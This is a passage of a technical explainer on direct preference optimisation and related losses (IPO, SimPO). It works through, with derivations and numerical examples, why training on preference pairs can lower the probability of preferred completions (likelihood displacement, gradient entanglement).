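# How preference optimisation changes the probabilities of preferred and dispreferred completions

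## How language models are trained on preference pairs

Preference optimisation fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example consists of a prompt and two completions, one of which a person or another model has ranked above the other. Training increases the probability of the preferred completion relative to that of the dispreferred one. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older procedure, developers train a separate model to score answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

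DPO often makes the preferred completion less likely, contrary to what one would expect. Suppose a model initially gives the preferred completion a probability of 0.4 and the dispreferred one 0.1, and after training gives them 0.3 and 0.01. The preferred completion was four times as likely as the dispreferred one and is now thirty times as likely, which is an improvement by the measure that DPO optimises. But their combined probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.31, so the probability of completions that nobody ranked has risen from 0.5 to 0.69.

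### From scores to the probability of a completion

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the network computes a vector $h_x$, the hidden state, from all the text $x$ that comes before. Every token $v$ in the vocabulary also has a vector of its own, its unembedding $W_v$. The inner product of the two vectors is the token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

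$$\pi_\theta(v \mid x) = \frac{\exp\langle W_v, h_x\rangle}{\sum_u \exp\langle W_u, h_x\rangle}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters, including the unembeddings. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one, and when one token loses probability, at least one other must gain some.

The probability of a whole completion is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?", the completion is "It is Paris", and each word is one token. If the model gives "It" a probability of 0.5, "is" 0.8 and "Paris" 0.9, the completion has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The natural logarithm of this product is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. Papers on preference training usually plot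 this sum, which is called the completion's log-probability.

Real answers are much longer, so their probabilities are tiny. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.6, has a log-probability of about −102, or a probability of less than one in 10⁴⁴. Nobody will ever sample that exact text. A user won't notice if its log-probability drops by another 20, but may notice which other texts have become more likely.

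### Supervised fine-tuning, the reference model and the pairs

Preference training usually comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers give the model examples of good answers and raise the probability of each token in them. They then keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and DPO measures every change against it.

In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT model generates two completions for each prompt and people choose the one they prefer. Pairs are on-policy if they come from the model in training and off-policy if they come from anywhere else, such as a public dataset. For their own dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used off-policy pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses from an unknown large model. They had no matching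 SFT model, so they made one by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on only the preferred completions. This keeps the reference model close to the data, and it also means that SFT has already raised the log-probabilities of the preferred completions before preference training begins.

Many recipes fall in between. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) had the starting model write five responses to each prompt, scored them with a ranking model, and paired the best with the worst. They did this once, before training, so the pairs began on-policy but became less so as the model changed. Most popular preference datasets now use a strong model instead of people as the judge, according to Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, did not have individual answers judged at all. They took preferred completions from a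 Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and dispreferred ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. The idea is that the gap in quality between the two completions matters more than which models wrote them.

"Dispreferred" means only "ranked lower". *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) gives an example of a pair whose responses scored 0.95 and 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both are good answers, but the loss still pushes the model away from the second.

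DPO is no longer the main tool at frontier labs. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes it as a way to get a solid model but not the best one, since most labs have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance. DPO remains common in open recipes, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2, both from late 2025, used variants of it.

### Deriving the DPO loss

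DPO starts from the same goal as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some reward $r(x,y)$ says how good completion $y$ is for prompt $x$, and the aim is a model that earns a high reward without straying far from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over completions sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises a larger divergence.

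This problem has an exact solution. With some algebra the objective becomes $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. The best choice is therefore to match that distribution exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In words, the best model takes the reference model and multiplies each completion's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible completion, which is hopeless for text. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

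$$r(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The term $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. It is positive for completions that are more likely than under the reference model and negative for those that are less likely.

The last ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons. It puts the probability that a rater picks $y^+$ over $y^-$ at $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the rewards enters. Both completions answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels. What is left contains nothing but log-probabilities that a computer can easily evaluate. Fitting the model to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

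$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^+) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward with $\pi_\theta$, the model in training, in place of $\pi^*$. At the start of training the model and its reference are identical, so the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for every pair. In the example where the preferred completion's probability fell from 0.4 to 0.3 and the dispreferred completion's fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss drops to 0.13 with $\beta = 1$. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) maps the loss for a reference model with the same starting probabilities. The loss is lowest where the dispreferred completion's probability is close to zero, whatever the preferred completion's probability is. Rafailov and colleagues described the gradient of the loss as raising the preferred completion's probability and lowering the dispreferred completion's. Each of the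 gradient's two terms has the effect they described when taken alone, but the sum need not have both effects.

### DPO, IPO and SimPO as functions of the margin

The margin is the log-probability of the preferred completion minus that of the dispreferred one:

$$M_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

$M_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity under the reference model, and $\bar M_\theta$ is the version that first divides each log-probability by the number of tokens in its completion. Three widely used losses can then each be written in one line. IPO stands for identity preference optimisation, and SimPO for simple preference optimisation.

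| Loss | Formula | Reference model | Length normalisation | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}}))$ | yes | no | none |
| IPO | $(M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}} - \tfrac{1}{2\tau})^2$ | yes | no | $\tfrac{1}{2\tau}$ above the reference margin |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta \bar M_\theta - \gamma)$ | no | yes | $\gamma$ |

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) warn in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this can lead to overfitting. Even if raters would split 80 to 20 on a pair, a dataset with only one or two judgements of that pair can easily show one completion winning every time. To fit a completion that always wins, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite difference in reward, and the optimal language model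 then gives the loser zero probability, however large the penalty for departing from the reference model. Their remedy, IPO, uses a squared loss that pulls the margin towards a fixed distance above the reference margin, with $\tau$ in the role of $\beta$. If there are two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and raters always choose the first, then DPO drives the probabilities to 1 and 0 for any $\beta$, while IPO with $\tau = 1$ stops at 0.62 and 0.38.

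IPO limits how far the margin can grow, but it does not prevent the preferred completion's probability from falling. If that probability falls from 0.4 to 0.3 while the dispreferred completion's falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the margin widens by $\log 7.5 \approx 2.01$. With $\tau = 0.25$ the IPO target is 2, so the loss is almost exactly at its minimum even though the preferred completion has lost a quarter of its probability.

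Measuring from the reference model also means that a model can reach zero loss on a pair and still rank the dispreferred completion higher, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows for IPO. Suppose the reference model puts the preferred completion's log-probability 30 below the dispreferred one's, as can happen when the preferred completion is much longer. With a target of 2, the loss reaches zero while the preferred completion is still 28 below, so further training on that pair won't correct the ranking.

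Meng and colleagues designed SimPO to address this mismatch. They found that after DPO training, the preferred completion had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO trains on that average directly, which removes the reference model and its memory use. Dividing by length is essential because every extra token adds a negative number to the sum. When Meng and colleagues left the division out, the model drifted towards longer and worse text. The target $\gamma$ sets how far the preferred completion should score above the dispreferred one, and they found that quality rose with $\gamma$ at first and then fell. The formula has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues relied on a small learning rate and varied data for that, and measured little drift.

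### Likelihood displacement

The name for the fall of the preferred completion comes from Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They consider any convex loss on the margin $M_\theta$ that initially rewards widening it, a class that contains DPO and IPO. (SimPO weights the two log-probabilities by length, so they treat it separately.) Let $\theta_{\text{init}}$ and $\theta_{\text{fin}}$ be the parameters before and after preference training on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and suppose that the loss went down. Likelihood displacement occurred if

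$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+ \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+ \mid x)$$

Displacement occurs for a single pair if the log-probability of the preferred completion falls. The definition does not include the dispreferred completion, although its log-probability normally falls further. For a dataset, the condition concerns an average, so a run can count as displacement even if many individual preferred completions become more likely.

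Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the completions that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for example when "Yes" loses probability to the same word with a space in front, which is a different token. They call it catastrophic when the completions that gain probability are substantially worse. In their experiments, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. Completions that are only somewhat worse fall between the two labels. Developers have to look at what the model now produces to tell which case they have, because the curves they usually watch track only the two completions in each pair.

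### How researchers noticed the fall

Before DPO, *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to lower the probability of unwanted text. To stop models from repeating themselves, it added a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$ on the probability $p$ of tokens that had already appeared. At the standard setting, the update raises the score of a token that is neither the target nor the penalised one only if the penalised token holds more than half of the probability. The loss also kept a separate term for the correct token, so the update always raised that token's score. DPO has no such term. Rafailov and colleagues used a version of unlikelihood training as a baseline in 2023.

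Razin and colleagues cite six papers from 2024 that report falling log-probabilities for preferred completions, with Pal, Yuan, Rafailov, Tajwar, Pang and Liu as first authors. One of them, *From r to Q* (2024), describes the fall as well observed and argues that it should happen. Averaged over completions sampled from the reference model, the implicit reward equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the two models differ. If developers built the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred completions, those completions resemble its samples, so their average implicit reward should also go down. The argument depends on that resemblance and does not cover reference models trained on other data.

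Other papers attributed the fall to limited model capacity, or to interference among many training examples and tokens. Razin and colleagues then produced it by training on a single prompt with one-token answers, including in models without supervised fine-tuning. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also shows the log-probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred completions falling in a 410-million-parameter model trained on the same Anthropic dialogues that Rafailov and colleagues used.

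## Theory: how one gradient step moves the two completions

Gradient descent lowers a loss in small steps. Each step moves the parameters a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient, which is the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. A single step on one pair of completions can make the preferred completion less likely.

### The DPO gradient

Let $g^+ = \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$ be the gradient of the preferred completion's log-probability, and $g^-$ the same for the dispreferred completion. The DPO loss depends on the parameters only through the margin, whose gradient is $g^+ - g^-$. The chain rule then gives

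$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, w\,(g^+ - g^-), \qquad w = \sigma\big(-\beta(M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

With learning rate $\eta$, a step changes the parameters by $C(g^+ - g^-)$, where $C = \eta\beta w$.

The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 at the start of training, rises towards 1 if the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round, and shrinks towards 0 as the margin grows. It shrinks faster when $\beta$ is larger. If the preferred completion's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and the dispreferred completion's from 0.1 to 0.01, the weight falls to 0.12 with $\beta = 1$ but only to 0.45 with $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the margin has to widen by about 22 before the weight reaches 0.1, which isn't much for answers of several hundred tokens. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight.

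The weight multiplies $g^+$ and $g^-$ equally, so it scales the step without changing its direction. It therefore can't explain why preferred completions become less likely. The cause must be in the difference $g^+ - g^-$. Subtracting $g^-$ lowers the dispreferred completion's log-probability, as intended, but it also changes the preferred completion's, and nothing in the loss limits that side effect.

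### One-token completions with free scores

A gradient step has no harmful side effect in the simplest case, where each completion is a single token and training can adjust every token's score independently. If the softmax gives token $v$ probability $p_v$, the gradient of $\log p_v$ with respect to the scores is $1 - p_v$ for $v$ and $-p_u$ for every other token $u$. Subtracting the dispreferred token's gradient from the preferred token's cancels the probabilities, leaving $+1$ for the preferred token, $-1$ for the dispreferred token and 0 for every other token.

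So the step raises one score, lowers another by the same amount and leaves the rest alone. The log-probabilities still all change, because the softmax denominator changes. To first order it grows by the factor $1 + C(p^+ - p^-)$, where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred tokens, and every log-probability drops by $C(p^+ - p^-)$ on top of the change in its own score. With four tokens and $C = 1$:

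| Token | Probability | Change in score | Change in log-probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.50 | +1 | +0.8 | +0.40 |
| Dispreferred | 0.30 | −1 | −1.2 | −0.36 |
| Unranked | 0.15 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.03 |
| Unranked | 0.05 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.01 |

These numbers are rates of change, and real steps are far smaller. With $C = 0.01$, the preferred token's log-probability goes up by about 0.008.

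In general the preferred token's log-probability changes by $C(1 - p^+ + p^-)$, which is always positive because $p^+$ is below 1. The preferred token also gains under steps of any size, because its score rises by $C$ and no other score rises, so the denominator grows by less than the factor $e^C$. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, prove a version of this for a language model in which only the last layer learns, assuming that the model initially spreads its probability evenly over some set of tokens.

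Displacement therefore needs either longer completions or scores that cannot move independently. In a real model, scores can't move independently because all the scores at a position come from the same hidden state. Suppose the hidden state is a single number $h$, currently zero, and three tokens have unembeddings 2 (preferred), 1 (dispreferred) and 4 (unranked). All three scores are zero, so each token has a probability of one third. The gradients of the unembeddings are multiples of $h$, so they are also zero, and training can widen the margin only by increasing $h$. Increasing $h$ by a small amount $\delta$ raises the three scores by $2\delta$, $\delta$ and $4\delta$. Subtracting the average rise of $2.33\delta$ gives log-probability changes of $-0.33\delta$, $-1.33\delta$ and $+1.67\delta$. The margin widens by $\delta$, but the preferred token becomes less likely. Razin and colleagues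 trace the falls they measured with one-token answers to this kind of geometry among the unembeddings.

### Gradient entanglement

The general case needs no assumption about how the network is built. For a small step, a quantity changes by the inner product of its gradient with the step. The step is $C(g^+ - g^-)$, so

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\big)$$

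$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2\big)$$

The change in each completion's probability depends partly on the other completion's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The preferred completion's probability falls when the inner product of the two gradients is larger than the squared norm of the preferred completion's gradient.

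Suppose $g^+$ has norm 1, $g^-$ has norm 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, so their inner product is 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. With $C = 1$, the preferred completion's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the dispreferred completion's by 1.6 − 4 = −2.4, so the margin grows by 1.8. If the norms are swapped, so that the preferred completion has the longer gradient, the changes are +2.4 and +0.6. The margin again grows by 1.8, but the dispreferred completion becomes more likely, which is a problem if training was meant to stop the model from producing it.

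The change in the margin is $C\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$, which is never negative. There are three possible outcomes:

| Preferred | Dispreferred | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| rises | falls | $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ is below both squared norms |
| falls | falls | $\Vert g^+\Vert^2 < \langle g^+, g^-\rangle < \Vert g^-\Vert^2$ |
| rises | rises | $\Vert g^-\Vert^2 < \langle g^+, g^-\rangle < \Vert g^+\Vert^2$ |

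A falling preferred completion together with a rising dispreferred one is impossible, since the margin would shrink.

If we divide the condition for a fall by the product of the two norms, we find that the preferred completion's probability falls when the cosine between the gradients exceeds $\|g^+\| / \|g^-\|$. A cosine is at most 1, so this can only happen if the dispreferred completion has the longer gradient. In the example the threshold is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.8, so the probability falls. A high cosine alone is not enough, because if the two gradients have equal length and a cosine of 0.99, the preferred completion's probability still rises, though very slowly.

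Yuan and colleagues report that the dispreferred completion's gradient often had the larger norm in their training runs. One reason may be that, as in the free-score case, less likely tokens have larger gradients, and DPO makes the dispreferred token ever less likely relative to the preferred one. In the free-score case, the squared norm of a token's gradient is $1 - 2p_v + \sum_u p_u^2$, which is 0.365 for the preferred token in the table and 0.765 for the dispreferred one. The number of tokens in a completion can also matter, because the completion's gradient is a sum over its tokens.

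When the scores are free, the preferred token gains probability because the squared norm of its gradient is larger than the inner product of the two gradients. In the table, the squared norm is 0.365 and the inner product is −0.435, so the difference is the +0.8 found before. The inner product can also be positive. If an unranked token holds 0.9 of the probability and the two ranked tokens hold 0.05 each, the inner product is about +0.72, but the squared norm is then 1.72, so the preferred token still gains.

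*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) states the same condition in terms of probability instead of log-probability. Multiplying a small change in log-probability by the probability gives the change in probability, so the two changes have the same sign, and a completion that is already unlikely loses little probability in absolute terms.

The calculation above is first-order and assumes a single pair and plain gradient descent. Real training averages the gradients of many pairs, usually with an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient, and a preferred completion can become less likely because of what the model learns from other prompts. The conditions therefore give the direction in which a pair pushes its own completions at a given moment, but not where a whole run will end.

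### Losses that weight the two sides differently

DPO gives $g^+$ and $g^-$ the same weight. Other losses don't, and their steps have the form $\eta(d^+ g^+ - d^- g^-)$ with two separate weights. The changes become

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx \eta\big(d^+\|g^+\|^2 - d^-\langle g^+, g^-\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \approx \eta\big(d^+\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - d^-\|g^-\|^2\big)$$

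If the cosine $\rho$ is zero or negative, any positive weights will raise the preferred completion and lower the dispreferred one. If it is positive, this happens only when the ratio of the weights lies in a certain range:

$$\rho\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|} \;\le\; \frac{d^+}{d^-} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}$$

Both completions' probabilities fall if the ratio of the preferred weight to the dispreferred weight is below this range, and rise if it is above. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the range the disentanglement band. When the preferred gradient has norm 1, the dispreferred gradient has norm 2 and their cosine is 0.8, the band runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO's ratio of 1 is below it, so both probabilities fall. Weights of 2 and 1 would change the preferred and dispreferred log-probabilities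 by +0.4 and −0.8. Weights of 3 and 1 would change them by +1.4 and +0.8, so too much weight on the preferred completion raises the dispreferred one too. The band narrows as the cosine rises, and at 0.99 it runs only from 1.98 to 2.02.

Differentiating a given loss with respect to each log-probability gives the ratio for that loss. Let $x^+$ be the preferred completion's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and $x^-$ the same for the dispreferred completion.

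| Loss | $d^+/d^-$ |
|---|---|
| DPO, IPO | 1 |
| SimPO | length of $y^-$ ÷ length of $y^+$ |
| DPO with an NLL term of strength $\lambda$ | $1 + \lambda/(\beta w)$ |
| DIL-BCE | $\sigma(-\log x^+)\,/\,\sigma(\log x^-)$ |

IPO's step has the same direction as DPO's until the margin overshoots the target, when IPO's weights become negative and the step reverses. Yuan and colleagues note that the widely used TRL library averages log-probabilities over tokens in its version of IPO, so that version has SimPO's ratio.

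SimPO's ratio helps when the dispreferred completion's gradient is larger only because that completion has more tokens. If it has twice as many tokens as the preferred one, the ratio is 2, which is in the middle of the band in the example. When the completions are the same length, SimPO has the same ratio as DPO and the same problem.

An NLL term, which directly rewards a higher log-probability for the preferred completion, adds to $d^+$ and leaves $d^-$ alone. It can easily add too much. With $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $w = 0.5$ the ratio is 21, and it goes up further as the margin grows and $w$ shrinks. (DPOP, the loss that Pal and colleagues proposed, strengthens the preferred side only while that completion is less likely than under the reference model.)

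DIL-BCE comes from imitation learning and has no margin. Each weight depends only on its own completion, so the weight on a dispreferred completion shrinks as that completion becomes less likely. The ratio of its two weights starts at 1, like DPO's. After the probabilities fall from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.01, the ratio is 6.3, whereas DPO's would still be 1. That is well above the band in the example, but the band moves during training as the norms and the cosine change. Chen and colleagues measured both the ratio and the band, and found that DIL-BCE stayed inside the band much more reliably than CPO, a loss with an NLL term whose ratio was often at or above the upper edge.

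### The argument from partial derivatives

A different explanation came earlier and has had a long life. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, argued that DPO lowers the probability of dispreferred completions faster than it raises the probability of preferred ones, so that models learn what to avoid and not what to say. They write the loss for one pair as

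$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{(x^+)^\beta}{(x^+)^\beta + (x^-)^\beta}$$

and differentiate it with respect to each of the two ratios:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x^+} = -\frac{\beta\,(x^-)^\beta}{x^+\big((x^+)^\beta + (x^-)^\beta\big)}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x^-} = \frac{\beta\,(x^-)^\beta}{x^-\big((x^+)^\beta + (x^-)^\beta\big)}$$

Dividing the first derivative by the second cancels almost everything, so the ratio of their sizes is $x^-/x^+$. Feng and colleagues assume that $x^+$ rises above 1 during training and $x^-$ falls below 1, so the ratio is less than 1 and keeps shrinking. Assuming that $x^+$ rises excludes likelihood displacement, but the ratio is below 1 whenever the margin has grown, even if $x^+$ has fallen.

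The algebra is right, but it doesn't settle what happens in training, because the size of the imbalance depends on the choice of variable. For the pair whose preferred completion fell in probability from 0.4 to 0.3 and whose dispreferred completion fell from 0.1 to 0.01, $x^+$ is 0.75 and $x^-$ is 0.1, so the derivative with respect to $x^-$ is 7.5 times as large as the derivative with respect to $x^+$. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) differentiates with respect to the probabilities themselves, which makes the dispreferred derivative 30 times as large. With respect to the log-probabilities, the two derivatives are $-\beta w$ and $+\beta w$, which are equal in size. The loss and the model are the same in all three cases. The imbalance comes from the chain rule, since the derivative with respect to a probability $p$ is the derivative with respect to $\log p$ divided by $p$,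 so the less probable completion has the larger derivative.

Nor is a partial derivative a speed. Gradient descent changes parameters, and the probabilities follow. The gradient of a probability with respect to the parameters is $p$ times the gradient of its log, so the $p$ cancels the $1/p$:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial p^-}\,\nabla_\theta p^- = \frac{\beta w}{p^-}\cdot p^- g^- = \beta w\, g^-$$

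Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, accept that DPO is balanced in log-probabilities and treat the imbalance as separate from likelihood displacement, but they still use the ratio to measure how fast the two probabilities change. In their example, the preferred and dispreferred tokens have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, and the derivative is five times as large on the dispreferred side. With free scores and $C = 1$, the preferred token's probability would rise by 0.10 × 0.92 = 0.092 and the dispreferred token's would fall by 0.02 × 1.08 = 0.022. The preferred token's probability would therefore change more than four times as fast, the opposite of what one would expect from the ratio. In general, the preferred probability rises by more than the dispreferred one falls whenever the preferred token is the more likely of the two and some probability is left for other tokens, because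 the difference is $C(p^+ - p^-)(1 - p^+ - p^-)$.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, call the imbalance the root cause of DPO's limitations. But their theorem about how probabilities change gives the same +0.092 and −0.022 when applied to this pair. The theorem assumes that the gradients of different scores are nearly orthogonal and similar in length. *SGDPO* (2025) also uses the ratio and reaches the same conclusion as Feng and colleagues.

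A stronger version of the claim concerns the limit as $p^-$ goes to zero. Yan and colleagues point out that the derivative with respect to $p^-$ then goes to infinity and the one with respect to $p^+$ goes to zero (for $\beta < 1$). This does not mean that the dispreferred completion causes a very large parameter update, although *InfoPO* (2025) concludes that it does. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives each completion a probability of 0.4. If the preferred completion is still at 0.4 and the dispreferred one has dropped to 4 × 10⁻¹¹, the derivative with respect to $p^-$ has risen from 0.125 to more than 200 million, but the factor $\beta w$ that multiplies $g^-$ in the update has fallen from 0.05 to 0.009. With free scores, the norm of $g^-$ never exceeds $\sqrt 2$, so the push against the dispreferred token gets weaker.

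Yan and colleagues produced displacement in a toy model, a small network that maps four prompts to probabilities over ten responses. The preferred responses became more likely at first and then less likely, while responses outside the dataset gained probability. Yan and colleagues take this as support for the argument from partial derivatives, but the network's shared weights are a better explanation. Each prompt has one best response, which is always the preferred one, and if each response to each prompt had its own freely adjustable score, no gradient step could have lowered the preferred response's probability.

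The original idea is still partly right, because an unlikely completion tends to have a longer log-probability gradient, which helps to satisfy the condition for both completions to fall. Feng and colleagues, who ran no experiments, also remarked informally that when two completions are nearly the same, the push against one partly cancels the push for the other. Gradient entanglement is the exact form of that remark. It would also explain how AdaDPO can help even if its rationale is wrong. AdaDPO multiplies the preferred side's weight by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at 2 in practice. For a pair like the one with norms 1 and 2, that would move the weights from below the band to inside it.

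### Completions that differ in one token

Pal and colleagues give a derivation for pairs that are identical except for one token, such as two solutions to a sum that differ in one digit in the middle. Yuan and colleagues restate it token by token. Both completions have $L$ tokens and differ only at position $m$. At each position the model has a probability distribution over the next token, and training directly adjusts the scores that determine this distribution.

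Before position $m$ the two completions have the same tokens in the same context. Their gradients are equal and cancel, so nothing changes.

At position $m$, the two completions still share the same context but have different tokens. This is the free-score case again, so the preferred token's log-probability rises by $C(1 - p^+ + p^-)$, which is $0.8C$ when $p^+ = 0.5$ and $p^- = 0.3$.

After position $m$ the tokens are the same but the contexts differ, since one contains the preferred token and the other the dispreferred one. Let $q^+$ be the model's distribution at such a position in the preferred completion, $q^-$ its distribution in the dispreferred one, and $t$ the token that both completions have there. The gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the scores differ by $q^- - q^+$, and the change for the preferred completion's token is

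$$C\Big[(1 - q^+_t)(q^-_t - q^+_t) - \sum_{v \ne t} q^+_v\,(q^-_v - q^+_v)\Big]$$

Pal and colleagues assume that the preferred context makes the shared token at least as likely as the dispreferred context does, and every other token no more likely. This is plausible for correct and incorrect solutions, because text is easier to predict after a correct step than after an incorrect one. Under this assumption, both parts of the expression are zero or negative, so the shared token becomes less likely. If the assumption were reversed, the token would become more likely.

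Suppose the preferred context gives the shared token 0.9 and one alternative 0.1, and the dispreferred context gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The change is 0.1 × (−0.2) − 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.04. Twenty such tokens would cancel the gain of 0.8 at the differing position, and thirty would lower the preferred completion as a whole by 0.4. In this model, a long identical ending can therefore make the whole preferred completion less likely, even though the step makes the preferred token at the differing position more likely.

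The derivation's second assumption is that the scores in both contexts are the same parameters, so the combined step applies to both. If each context had its own free scores, the tokens after position $m$ in the preferred completion would receive only the push from $g^+$, and their probabilities would rise. Real networks are between these two cases because they share parameters between similar contexts, but not completely.

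The cancellation before position $m$ is also less exact in a real network, as Yuan and colleagues show for a model with a trainable last layer. The update at the differing token changes the unembeddings, which every earlier position also uses. When the completions share a long beginning, this can make both of their probabilities rise or both fall, even though the probabilities at the differing token move in the right direction.

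They tested the theory on the language model GPT-2 small, which had to label tweets as positive or negative. The preferred completion gave the right label and the dispreferred one the wrong label. The preferred completion's log-probability rose when the completions were just the labels, fell when "sentiment" was added after the label, and fell further when "sentiment based on my judgement" was added. The cosine between the two completions' gradients was negative for the bare labels after the first steps and positive for the longer completions, and it increased with the length of the ending. At the level of individual tokens, the gradients of "positive" and "negative" had negative inner products, and the gradients of some of the words that the two completions shared had cosines close to 1.

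The results are in the order the derivation predicts, but the inequality gave the wrong prediction in the two runs with longer endings. In those runs the inner product did not exceed the squared norm of the preferred gradient, so the preferred completion's probability should have risen, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation is too inaccurate here. If that is right, the inner product is a good guide to which pairs are at risk, but the exact threshold is unreliable for steps of realistic size.

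Pal and colleagues treated edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one completion into the other, as a warning sign for displacement. On the general-purpose preference data that Razin and colleagues used, edit distance did not predict displacement, but the CHES score, a similarity measure built from the model's hidden states, did. Two completions that share few words can still have very similar gradients, which edit distance does not capture.

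## Theory: which completions gain the lost probability

When both completions in a pair become less likely, other completions gain the lost probability. There are two main explanations of which ones gain. Razin and colleagues give a geometric explanation, in which a training step moves the hidden state and tokens whose unembeddings point in the direction of the movement become more likely, whatever those tokens mean. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) attributes the gain to the softmax, which moves probability to the token that is already the most likely when training pushes down an unlikely one.

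### Movement of the hidden state

In a real network, the hidden state is the output of many layers, and training changes it by changing their parameters. Razin and colleagues simplify this by treating every hidden state as a vector that training can change directly, along with the unembeddings. Their model keeps only the network's last step, in which the hidden state is multiplied by the unembeddings.

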